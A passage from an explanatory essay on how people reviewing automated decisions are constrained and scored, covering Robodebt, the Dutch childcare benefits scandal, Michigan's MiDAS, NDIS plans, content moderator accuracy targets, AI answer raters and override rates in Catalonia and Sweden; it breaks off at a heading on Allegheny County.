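Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. The department oversaw Centrelink, which pays benefits. Its software compared the earnings people reported to Centrelink with those their employers reported to the tax office. Centrelink calculates benefits fortnightly, but the tax figure could cover a whole year, so the software spread it evenly over the fortnights.

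A student might earn $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns nothing while on the benefit and truthfully reports this. Her tax record shows $20,800 for the year, which averages $800 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
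|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | $0 | $350 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $4,550 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $4,550, and a 10 percent recovery fee would bring it to $5,005.

Another student might earn $800 every fortnight of the year, claim the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hide his wages. His tax record would also show $20,800, and he really would owe $4,550. Nobody could distinguish the two students by their annual totals, but a few payslips would show which one owed the money.

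A public inquiry found that the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, according to a summary of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. The following year it settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero.

### What could a Centrelink officer correct?

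Before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its records with tax data but used a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. According to extracts from the commission's report published on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), it manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

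Robodebt left most of this work to the recipient. According to further extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, recipients had to provide details that contradicted the tax figure, or the scheme would automatically raise a debt. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a recipient might need payslips several years old.

Centrelink sent more than 232,000 letters between July 2016 and January 2017, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink officers told to chase debts they know are wrong* (2017). That is a rate of more than 400,000 a year, about twenty times the number of files officers had reviewed by hand. The department's general manager, Hank Jongen, said the old method was very time-consuming and let staff address relatively few overpayments.

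In January 2017 the journalist Pat McGrath reported that management had told Centrelink branch staff, in an internal memo, to send anyone disputing a debt to an online portal and to "not cancel the activity under any circumstances" (McGrath (2017), *Leaked Centrelink memo shows staff told not to process debt disputes*). A written order from management is good evidence of a ban on processing disputes. But it applied to front-desk staff, and an agency may have ordinary reasons to keep disputes away from the front desk if a specialist can deal with them properly.

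A week later, the campaign group GetUp published an anonymous letter from someone who said they were one of those specialists. The writer, a compliance officer, said managers had told officers not to correct an error they could prove unless the recipient had pointed it out. The writer also said officers could not consider payslips the recipient had already sent in, according to *Centrelink staff told not to fix mistakes in debt notices* (Knaus, 2017). GetUp's *Whistleblower* (2017) adds that the same restriction applied on appeal. A recipient who didn't understand how averaging worked would have had trouble identifying the error, even if the officer had seen it at once.

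Jongen denied the allegations and said that staff reviewed the anomalies the system picked up. But the Guardian, which published Knaus's article, said a high-ranking person who had recently left Centrelink had verified the claims, and that another compliance officer had given it a similar account. The public sector union said its members could validate "a number of the points."

In early 2016, a year before the letter, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her signed email makes the letter's account of the instructions much easier to believe.

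The letter also said that if officers tried to fix an error, their work would be "returned as wrong" and they would have to cancel the correction. If true, whoever checked their work was treating a more accurate result as a mistake. Taylor's email, as quoted, doesn't mention this, and the letter didn't say whether returned work lowered an officer's quality score. The checkers may have been enforcing the ban on unprompted corrections rather than comparing decisions with the software's. In that case, an officer who overrode the system to fix an error the recipient had reported would have passed the check.

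Luke Baker, who heard appeals as an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the commission that the debt team used to supply an explanation of each debt, but that Robodebt debts came without one. He also said staff got no training in how to review decisions based on averaging (InDaily (2023)). Reviewers in that position may have little basis for disagreeing with a decision, even if they are free to do so.

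A Senate committee also heard about the ban's effects. Its report, excerpted in barnoldlaw (2022), uses the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury to show that employees could not override automated processes.

### The spreadsheet in the office

The most specific evidence about how Centrelink measured officers comes from a man who worked as a compliance officer from May to December 2015 and testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson. He told the Robodebt Royal Commission that his office ranked officers on a spreadsheet by the number of calls they made and debts they raised. He said managers would not tell officers what the targets were, only whether they were meeting them. His signed statement is among the exhibits in the commission's *Day 41 − Hearing Block 4* (2023).

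Measuring officers by the number of debts they raise discourages corrections, because checking a file takes time and stopping a false debt earns no credit. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to raise a debt from an averaged figure, or an hour if she first checks whether the debt is real. In a seven-hour day, she can raise 21 debts without checking or check seven files. If three of those seven debts are false, her total for the day is four.

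Simpson described one office in the year the scheme began, so his account doesn't show how Centrelink measured officers in 2017 or 2018. In January 2017, Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, wrote to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that staff had told him they had a daily debt quota. The department denied it.

The evidence of a department-wide target is better. Karen Harfield, who ran the department's customer compliance division, told the commission that senior staff resisted overhauling the scheme because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily (2022)). A manager who has to deliver a set number of interventions has reason to count what each officer produces. It's plausible that Simpson's spreadsheet came about this way, although he didn't link it to the target in his testimony.

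### What happened to staff who objected?

Simpson said managers told him and his colleagues that their job was to carry out the policy, not to question it. He left after about six months.

Tenille Collins, a former director in the department, testified that in December 2016 she switched off automatic debts for people who had not answered their letters. Collins said that her superior, who died in 2021, screamed at her for about an hour after finding out, and had threatened her job many times. Collins believed the department went back to averaging some months after she switched off the debts.

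*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the Commonwealth, alleging that she was mistreated after raising concerns with her superiors.

More senior officials have also faced consequences. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the proposal that became Robodebt.

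The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including genuine consultation with frontline staff when the agency designs new programs and better ways to hear and answer their feedback. These two changes would have helped Taylor, who had put her objection in writing. But no recommendation deals with ranking officers by the debts they raise. An officer in Simpson's position could now have a better way to report that the debts were false and still rank lower on the spreadsheet for not raising them.

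### Childcare allowances in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also treated dual nationality as a ground for suspicion, and parents lost their allowance without learning why.

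The software scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator. The Dutch software chose whom to investigate, while Centrelink's also calculated the debt. An official checking a flagged file could in principle find nothing wrong and close it.

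The official had much less freedom if she found a small mistake. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers €8,000, and the parent pays €1,900 of the remaining €2,000. Because 99 percent of the cost has been paid, a proportional rule would reduce the allowance by 1 percent, and the parent would repay €80. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay all €8,000. Even if the official thought the mistake was innocent, she could not choose a smaller penalty.

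*Ongekend onrecht*, the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, discusses a study of whether the tax authority could set the allowance proportionally, so officials had considered an alternative to the all-or-nothing rule. That rule removed discretion over the consequences of a mistake, which made a risk flag far more dangerous than a request for a second look. The rule would still have ruined families if the model had flagged only files with real mistakes.

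*Unprecedented injustice*, the English edition of the Dutch House of Representatives' report, has a section on the "business case" for closer monitoring of allowances. A business case compares what a programme should bring in with what it costs, so it gives managers a reason to want recoveries. But it covers the programme as a whole, and doesn't establish that the tax authority gave each official a quota, still less that it scored officials on agreeing with the risk model.

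A second parliamentary inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how the benefits scandal could have happened. The government has had trouble identifying whom it wronged. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. NRC relied on seven sources and internal emails and memos.

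### Michigan removes its staff, then brings them back

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than either of these programmes. From October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could decide without any human check that a person had committed fraud (GovTech). It reviewed cases from as far back as 2007. Some of the people it wrongly accused faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016).

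MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed the more than 20,000 of these that the computer had decided alone and found that 93 percent were wrong (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). Caseworkers' performance metrics could not have affected these decisions, because no caseworker took part in them.

The 93 percent figure comes from that review, not from the state's Auditor General, who published a separate report on the system in April 2016. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a similar figure, 92 percent, to the state auditor, based on how often fraud findings failed on appeal. This is weak confirmation, since people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

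The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had been involved to some extent. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017)). If the remaining cases were reversed at the same rate, about two-thirds of the fraud findings in the two groups were wrong.

Staff involvement may not be the reason the error rate was half as high, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. For example, a case may have reached an employee because the claimant had answered a letter, and such cases could differ from the rest. Even if staff caught many errors, they still let thousands through. The cases also appear to date from the years when the computer could also decide cases alone, so we can't use them to judge what happened after August 2015, when the agency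 ended automatic decisions and required trained staff to make every fraud determination.

The agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages in 72 percent of the 6,872 reversals, or about 4,950 cases. Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale. A man who earns $1,300 a week for five weeks and is then laid off has made $6,500 in the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming unemployment benefits. Michigan's staff were involved in thousands of decisions with this mistake.

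The available evidence doesn't explain why the caseworkers let it pass. They may have trusted the system, lacked the authority to ask for weekly wages, or been short of time. Old cases took up a third of the agency's workload in 2014, according to a report by the firm CSG quoted by GovTech, and they were more complicated than new ones. There is no evidence on whether the agency gave its staff targets, so Michigan can't be used as an example of caseworkers penalized for disagreeing with a machine.

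Bridge Michigan described MiDAS as a system designed to operate without human oversight. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million after completing its reviews (Michigan Talent Investment Agency). Its director wrote to the Auditor General that the agency began working with the consulting firm Deloitte in 2022 on a $78 million replacement (Dale 2023).

### Disability budgets that staff may not amend

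Australia has since planned another automated system, to set disabled people's budgets under the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The scheme pays for their support and is run by the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA). Computer tools already help to draft participants' plans, but staff can change a draft before finalizing it, according to *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a guide by Carevo, a company in the sector.

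In 2025 The Guardian reported on an internal briefing about a new process, due to begin in mid-2026. A computer program would generate each participant's plan, and staff would have "no discretion to amend" it. The NDIA describes the process quite differently in public, promising in *A new way of planning* that trained staff will always approve plans and will spend more time with participants than they do now.

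The two accounts are compatible, because approving a budget isn't the same as being able to change it. The process would work roughly like this:

1. A trained assessor interviews the participant about daily life and writes a report on the support they need.
2. Software turns the assessment into a budget.
3. An NDIA official, called a delegate, either accepts the assessment behind the budget or asks for a replacement assessment.
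4. If the delegate accepts it, the budget goes into the participant's plan.

Carevo quotes a statement that the delegate's only decision about the budget is whether to accept or replace the assessment. Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* likewise cites reports that delegates cannot directly amend an amount they think is wrong.

This lets the delegate correct some errors. If the assessor forgot to record that a man needs help at night, a new assessment can include it. But if the assessment is accurate and the formula gives too little for people with his condition, a second accurate assessment would produce the same budget. The delegate could get him more money only if somebody overstated his needs.

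Staff who use jobseeker profiling or child-welfare screening tools can often override a score, but every budget approved by NDIA delegates would match the software's figure. The agreement rate on amounts would be 100 percent even without an adherence target, so it would not show whether delegates thought the budgets were right. The NDIA could learn more by counting requests for replacement assessments and recording the reasons.

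The NDIA expects assessments of this kind to help make budgets fairer and more consistent. That aim is reasonable, since two people with the same needs shouldn't get different amounts because they had different planners. But a formula can achieve it and still be consistently wrong about some group of people, and someone outside the process would then have to correct the error. Disability organizations doubt that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, could do this. The Tribunal would not be able to vary a participant's plan, according to the Australian Autism Alliance's joint statement, *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on 'Computer-Generated NDIS Plans'*.

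The plans were still unsettled in March 2026. Barrett writes that the news site Crikey reported that month on internal documents in which senior technology staff warned that the July start was at critical risk. The disability organization PWDA (2026) also complained that month that the government's consultation materials, published in January, gave no details of possible changes to how the agency would calculate budgets. PWDA also found it unclear how the assessment tools would work in practice.

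## How are outsourced content moderators scored, and against what?

A content moderator decides whether a post on a social media platform stays up or comes down. She can choose whichever answer she thinks is right, which the NDIA's delegates will not be able to do. But an auditor may then judge the same post, and she can lose her job if they disagree too often. Most of the moderators in the best-known accounts worked for contractors such as Cognizant and CPL, not for the platforms.

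Those accounts date mainly from 2017 to 2019, when software often flagged the posts but moderators were scored on whether they agreed with a human auditor. The scoring is still relevant to reviewers of automated recommendations because it shows how people act when they are scored against someone else's opinion. The platforms have also since given much of the work to AI models, and Meta has reportedly trained its models on moderators' past decisions.

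### A week's decisions in Phoenix

Newton (2019), in *The Trauma Floor*, interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. One of them, whom he calls Miguel, reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had to judge whether a post broke the rules and, if it did, which rule, and it counted as an error if he correctly deleted a post but gave the wrong reason.

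Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 weekly decisions. A quality assurance worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, decided those posts again. Full-time Facebook employees then audited some of that worker's decisions, and the two rounds together produced Miguel's accuracy score. (The arrangement varied. A CPL moderator in Dublin told The National that Facebook employees did the quality assurance on her work.)

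A random sample includes posts the moderator left up as well as posts he deleted, so it avoids the problem in Croydon, where managers had time to review only deviations from the rating. Its weakness is that the auditor's decision is treated as the right answer. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the decision would count as correct. Facebook's own employees could catch the mistake, but only if they happened to audit that post.

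Moderators and auditors could also disagree because they were following different instructions. Besides its public standards, Facebook had longer internal guidelines and a 15,000-word supplement on difficult questions. Managers posted further updates on an internal feed that didn't show them in chronological order. A former moderator said that during the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers said to remove a video and a few hours later said to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of the feed.

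### Targets of 95 and 98 percent

The target in Phoenix was 95 percent. The site had never met it for long, and its score was around 92 percent when Newton's article appeared. Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, had a target of 98 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), which summarized a later investigation by The Verge. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the Tampa site regularly missed its target. A former moderator in Dublin told The Irish Times that CPL had raised its target from 95 to 98 percent.

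Packt Hub, a technology site, described the 98 percent target in Tampa as a term of Cognizant's contract with Facebook. That would give Cognizant a reason to press its staff to meet it, but it isn't clear whether Facebook ever cut a contractor's payment over a low score.

Cognizant moderators in Phoenix risked dismissal if their scores fell below 95 percent. The company first offered coaching and a remedial program, which three former moderators said was often a pretext for dismissing people. Paul Barrett (2020) reports in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* that CPL let go of two Dublin moderators, Chris Gray and Sean Burke, after about nine months and a year respectively, for allegedly missing its accuracy standards.

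A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories he had heard did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. The company also told Barrett that the firms it contracts with don't enforce quotas and encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Gray, however, remembered daily plans that allowed 30 to 60 seconds a post.

The targets look very high compared with Facebook's own estimate of its error rate. In November 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten. If nearly everyone is below the target, managers can send almost anyone to the remedial program and use the score to justify it.

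### One error in fifty

If a site audits 50 decisions per moderator each week, as in Phoenix, and sets a target of 98 percent, as in Tampa, a moderator can make only one error in the sample and still meet it. A second would lower her score to 96 percent.

If her true accuracy is exactly 98 percent and her errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or 36.4 percent. The chance of exactly one error is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or 37.2 percent. She therefore passes in about 74 percent of weeks and fails in the other 26 percent, even though her true accuracy meets her employer's target.

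| True accuracy | Chance of missing the target with 50 audits (1 error allowed) | With 200 audits (4 errors allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 5% |
| 98% | 26% | 37% |
| 95% | 72% | 97% |
| 92% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Auditing more decisions makes it easier to tell a moderator who is 99 percent accurate from one who is 95 percent accurate, but it doesn't help a moderator whose accuracy is exactly at the target, because slight bad luck can still put her score below it. To avoid punishing bad luck, an employer could set the threshold for discipline well below its target accuracy.

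It could also wait for repeated failures, but if the 98 percent moderator is scored weekly, she has about an even chance of failing three weeks in a row at some point in a year.

### Why guess the auditor's answer?

In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), Google researchers Yang, Smart and Theron treat subjective judgment and bias as a concern for auditors as well as for the people they audit.

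Suppose the auditor is right about 95 percent of posts. A perfect moderator would disagree with her on the other 5 percent, score 95 percent on average and miss the 98 percent target in 72 percent of weeks. A second moderator, who has studied the auditor's habits and matches her answers 99 percent of the time, would miss the target in 9 percent of weeks. But he would be wrong about at least 4 percent of posts, because he would copy most of her mistakes.

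The second moderator is in much the same position as the nurse whose bonus depended on matching her supervisor's estimate. One of the Dublin moderators told The Irish Times that "you're trying to second-guess the system" rather than just looking at a post objectively.

A moderator who disagreed with an audit could appeal, which workers in Phoenix called "getting the point back." Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a more experienced colleague to approve each one before the auditor saw it. Some disputes went up to Facebook, but former moderators said Facebook didn't always answer before Cognizant fired the moderator.

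In The Irish Times' *Life as a Facebook moderator*, Gray said auditors in Dublin checked 200 to 250 of a moderator's decisions a month, so a 98 percent target allowed four or five errors, or about one a week. He said auditors typically flagged about that many. Getting a single point back could therefore decide whether he met the target, and he spent his weeks justifying old decisions when he should have been concentrating on new ones. His auditors had a reason to refuse, because someone was checking their decisions too.

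A former auditor in Phoenix told Newton that moderators had waited by his car five or six times in a year to intimidate him into changing a mark. Appeals can correct an auditor's mistakes, but when jobs depend on single points, they also reward moderators who keep arguing. A moderator can avoid the argument by choosing the answer they expect the auditor to give.

### Treating users alike

The platforms have a good reason to want moderators to agree. If two people post the same joke, the result shouldn't depend on whether a moderator in Phoenix or Manila reviews it. TikTok (2026) said that it strives to apply its policies consistently. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, told Barrett that the company's detailed rules were meant to leave moderators as little discretion as possible, because only specific rules could work for billions of posts a day.

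This argument is stronger for moderation than for nursing care. How long a man with a broken hip needs care depends on his condition, whatever his insurer's policy is. But a platform writes its own rules, and the correct decision is usually the one they require. Facebook's rules at the time allowed "autistic people should be sterilized" but prohibited the same sentence about men, because sex was a protected characteristic and autism was not. Miguel found the first sentence offensive, but if he had deleted it, he would have been replacing Facebook's rule with his own, and other moderators might have applied different ones.

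However, a decision can be bad even when everybody agrees on it. In 2016 Facebook removed the photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam. The removal followed the written rules against nudity, so a moderator who deleted the photograph could have earned full marks. After a public outcry, Facebook restored it and created an exception for newsworthy material. A moderator who had left it up would have been right, even though the rules did not yet allow it.

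The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions, has written that a review system should treat all users fairly. Scale makes this harder. The Board noted that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

Fairness to users is a reason to score moderators against the rules, but it doesn't justify treating one auditor's interpretation of those rules as final, particularly if auditors interpret them differently. A platform can measure consistency directly by sending the same post to several moderators who don't know each other's answers.

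### TikTok and Meta since 2025

The most detailed recent account of scoring comes from TikTok's London office. Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed eleven of its workers, with support from a trade union, before mass layoffs in August 2025. Moderators said their target was first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds a video. They also had to keep their accuracy above 90 percent.

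Posts that caused disagreement went to a quality analyst. Julius, a former moderator, said that anyone who scored below 90 percent three times in a row was put on a performance improvement plan, which he described as a way of getting rid of people. Moderators often disputed their marks, as in Phoenix and Dublin.

Raises depended on performance reviews. Julius said that a colleague who did just 0.2 percent better than you might get a bonus when you didn't. If he meant accuracy, the difference is almost certainly luck. Even if TikTok audited 1,000 decisions by each of two moderators whose true accuracy was 90 percent, their scores would usually differ by more than 0.2 points.

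Much of this work is now disappearing. TikTok has laid off moderators and relies more on AI, according to the OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025). Meta announced in March 2026 that it would reduce its use of outside contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models have already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. The company wants them to handle 90% of tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites a Financial Times report.

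People will still review complex cases and help to train and evaluate the models (The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026)). A harder mix of posts could make an old accuracy target much more difficult to meet. Suppose a moderator agrees with her auditor on 99.5 percent of easy posts and 80 percent of hard ones. If nine posts in ten are easy, she scores about 98 percent. If software takes most of the easy posts and leaves her with equal numbers of easy and hard ones, her score falls to about 90 percent, even though she is no worse at her job.

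Meta says that its language models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports employees' complaints that the models remove harmless posts. Employees have also complained that the models struggle with nuance, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)). Neither article explains how Meta decided which answers were errors. The Decoder also reports that Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers had learned to match their auditors, the models will have learned the auditors' mistakes along with the rules.

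Three Meta employees describe a similar risk in a theoretical paper, *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). They write that automated systems now decide nearly every eligible post, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring quality. But those people share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring. If both misread a rule in the same way, the accuracy figure will be too high, and the audit won't reveal it. They do not claim to describe Meta's own practice.

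### When a model labels the post or marks the work

It is unclear whether moderators at Meta, TikTok or their contractors see a model's suggested answer before they decide, or whether a language model audits their decisions. The accounts above describe neither practice, but they mostly concern working conditions and job losses, so the omission is weak evidence that neither is used. Either practice would change what a moderator's score rewards.

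If the moderator and the auditor both see a model's label, the moderator no longer has to learn the auditor's habits to score well. The label is a good guess at what the auditor will decide, because the auditor has seen it too, so the moderator can get a high score in her first week by copying it.

A language model that did the auditing could check all 1,500 of a moderator's weekly decisions instead of 50, which would nearly eliminate sampling noise. But if the model were right about 95 percent of posts, a perfect moderator would almost never meet the 98 percent target, because the model would mark about 75 of her decisions wrong each week and the target allows 30. With a human auditor of the same accuracy and a sample of 50, she would still meet the target in 28 percent of weeks, by luck.

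A single model is also likely to repeat its mistakes. If it always classifies reclaimed slurs as hate speech, every moderator will soon learn to delete posts that contain them. Human auditors vary more, so their individual errors are harder to learn. An employer could have a person review each disagreement between the moderator and the model. This would protect moderators who were right, but it would miss posts on which both were wrong.

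### People who rate AI answers

Companies that develop AI models also pay people to compare and grade the models' answers, often through an outside vendor. Buteau's blog post *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* lists several ways to check this work, including review by peers, decisions by experts and "gold tasks," which are questions whose answers the vendor has already settled. He argues that the results should update each worker's score and influence which tasks the vendor sends them next.

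Many questions have no settled answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer. For these, a vendor can score raters by consensus, counting a rating as good if most other raters gave the same one. Buteau doesn't discuss scoring people this way, and it isn't clear how common it is.

Consensus works well when raters make unrelated mistakes. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. But consensus works badly when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose raters compare two answers to a medical question. The first is better written but gets the dose of a drug wrong, and only 30 percent of raters notice. A rater who looks up the dose and prefers the second answer will agree with 30 percent of her colleagues, when she could have agreed with 70 percent by ignoring what she found. Looking up the dose also takes time, so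 a rater paid for consensus is better off not checking.

If a gold task included the wrong dose, a rater who caught it would get credit, just as a careful nurse would for catching a seeded error. But the vendor can write such a task only after someone has found the mistake.

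## What do override rates and appeal results show?

Outsiders can rarely test reviewers with deliberately planted errors, so they have to judge human review by whatever figures the organization releases. Two common figures are the override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the recommendation, and the share of appeals that succeed.

### Ninety-five percent agreement in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend, harm themselves, attack others or break furlough terms. Staff interview each inmate at least every six months and score him on 10 risk factors in the short version or 43 in the full one. Software turns the scores into a low, medium or high risk rating, which informs decisions about furlough, transfers and parole.

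*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, by the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes the tool eleven years after its introduction. About 750 people worked with it every day, including about 100 "validators," who decided whether the rating fit the data their colleagues had entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the validators' decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more."

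That puts the override rate at 5 percent or less, but Camps gave no dates or number of cases. Euronews (2024) cites an audit according to which RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. At two ratings a year each, that is about 15,400 ratings, so a 5 percent rate would mean about 770 overrides a year, or eight for each validator. (This combines figures from different years, so it only gives a rough idea of the scale.)

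The Eticas Foundation, which carried out the audit, says that in most cases staff seem to accept the algorithm's rating by default. They may, but validators would also agree with most ratings if the ratings were sensible. The published accuracy figures don't settle the matter. AlgorithmWatch cites an official report from 2014, which gave the tool a sensitivity of 77 percent (the share of reoffenders it had rated medium or high) and a specificity of 57 percent (the share of non-reoffenders it had rated low). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 percent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. The three figures are consistent if about 11 percent of the inmates reoffended:

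| Of 1,000 inmates | Rated medium or high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| 109 who reoffended | 84 | 25 |
| 891 who did not | 383 | 508 |

By this standard, about 41 percent of the ratings were wrong, yet the validators reportedly changed no more than 5 percent. But a validator can't know which of the 467 inmates in the middle column will reoffend, and "medium risk" can be a fair rating for an inmate who never does. A careful reader of the file could have caught only some of the 408 wrong ratings, and nobody has published how many. The 2014 figures also describe an earlier version of the tool. According to the newspaper Ara, the Catalan government has since put RisCanvi's success rate at 75 to 80 percent and acknowledged that the tool sometimes misses dangerous inmates.

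The validators' agreement rate may also leave out disagreements that staff resolve before validation. A psychologist who expects the software to rate an inmate too harshly could score one of the risk factors more leniently. The software would then return the rating she wanted, and the validator would have nothing to override.

### Did Swedish caseworkers defy the computer?

Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used a statistical tool since 2020 to help decide which jobseekers to send to a private provider for training or guidance. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* explains that the first version was a neural network that estimated a person's chance of finding work within six months. The tool combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and classified the person as suitable for the program, too near to the job market, or too far from it.

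*Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) reports that caseworkers were told to generally follow the software's recommendation, though they could override it in individual cases. They were also told not to edit the explanation that the software wrote for the jobseeker. One might expect very few overrides under these rules.

*Månadsrapport* (2024), by the Swedish consultancy Werket, estimates that the tool found about 268,000 people suitable for the program between May 2023 and April 2024. The agency referred about 118,000 of them and left out the other 150,000, or 55.8 percent. The share left out was 49.5 percent in Werket's December calculation, and 38.3 percent in an earlier version of the program three years before.

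Most of the 150,000 cases may not be overrides, although Werket headlined its article "The computer says yes, but AF says no." The government cut the budget for these services in the autumn of 2023, and Werket thinks the cut probably kept thousands of people out. The record looks the same whether a caseworker disagreed with the tool or agreed but had no place to offer. Some jobseekers may also have found work before anyone referred them.

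The instructions may have mattered too. In a report to the government, Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) described the tool's answer as only part of the basis for a decision and said the caseworker's overall assessment decided the matter, whether the answer was yes or no. That sounds much looser than the instruction Berman and colleagues describe. The agency had also introduced a new model in April 2023, so the model, the budget and possibly the instructions all changed within about a year.

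Werket divided the suitable jobseekers into the tool's three levels, which determine how much the provider earns. The agency left out 58 percent of those at level A, 63 percent at level B and 47 percent at level C. If the cuts were the cause, they affected the levels unevenly. Somebody was choosing whom to leave out, but the figures don't show whether caseworkers decided each case on its merits. Werket asked what help the 150,000 had received instead, and the agency replied that compiling the data would take too long. The estimate also excludes the opposite kind of disagreement, where a caseworker refers someone the tool has turned down.

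### Three offices that override 3 percent of cases

A low override rate is as hard to interpret as a high one. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 30 of them. The first has a very accurate model and careful reviewers. In the second, the model makes far more mistakes, but the reviewers approve nearly everything unread and change a few cases roughly at random. The third uses the same model as the second, and its reviewers notice 150 of the model's 200 errors, but they can correct only 30 without missing their 97 percent adherence target.

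| Office | Overrides where the model is wrong | Overrides where the model is right | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 27 of 30 (90%) | 3 of 970 (0.3%) | 3% |
| Inattentive reviewers | 6 of 200 (3%) | 24 of 800 (3%) | 3% |
| Silenced reviewers | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0 of 800 (0%) | 3% |

The offices all have the same override rate, but they differ in how often their reviewers override correct and incorrect recommendations. Inattentive reviewers override both equally often. If reviewers override incorrect recommendations more often than correct ones, they are contributing their own judgment.

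Silenced reviewers are harder to identify. They also override more often where the model is wrong, but they override only 15 percent of its errors. Reviewers who read 15 percent of the files carefully and approved the rest unread would produce the same numbers. To tell the two groups apart, the employer would have to ask reviewers for their opinion before it counted, or remove the target and see whether overrides increased.

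Splitting the cases also requires knowing when the model was wrong, and employers usually don't know that. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault allowed researchers to find out when the model was wrong.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

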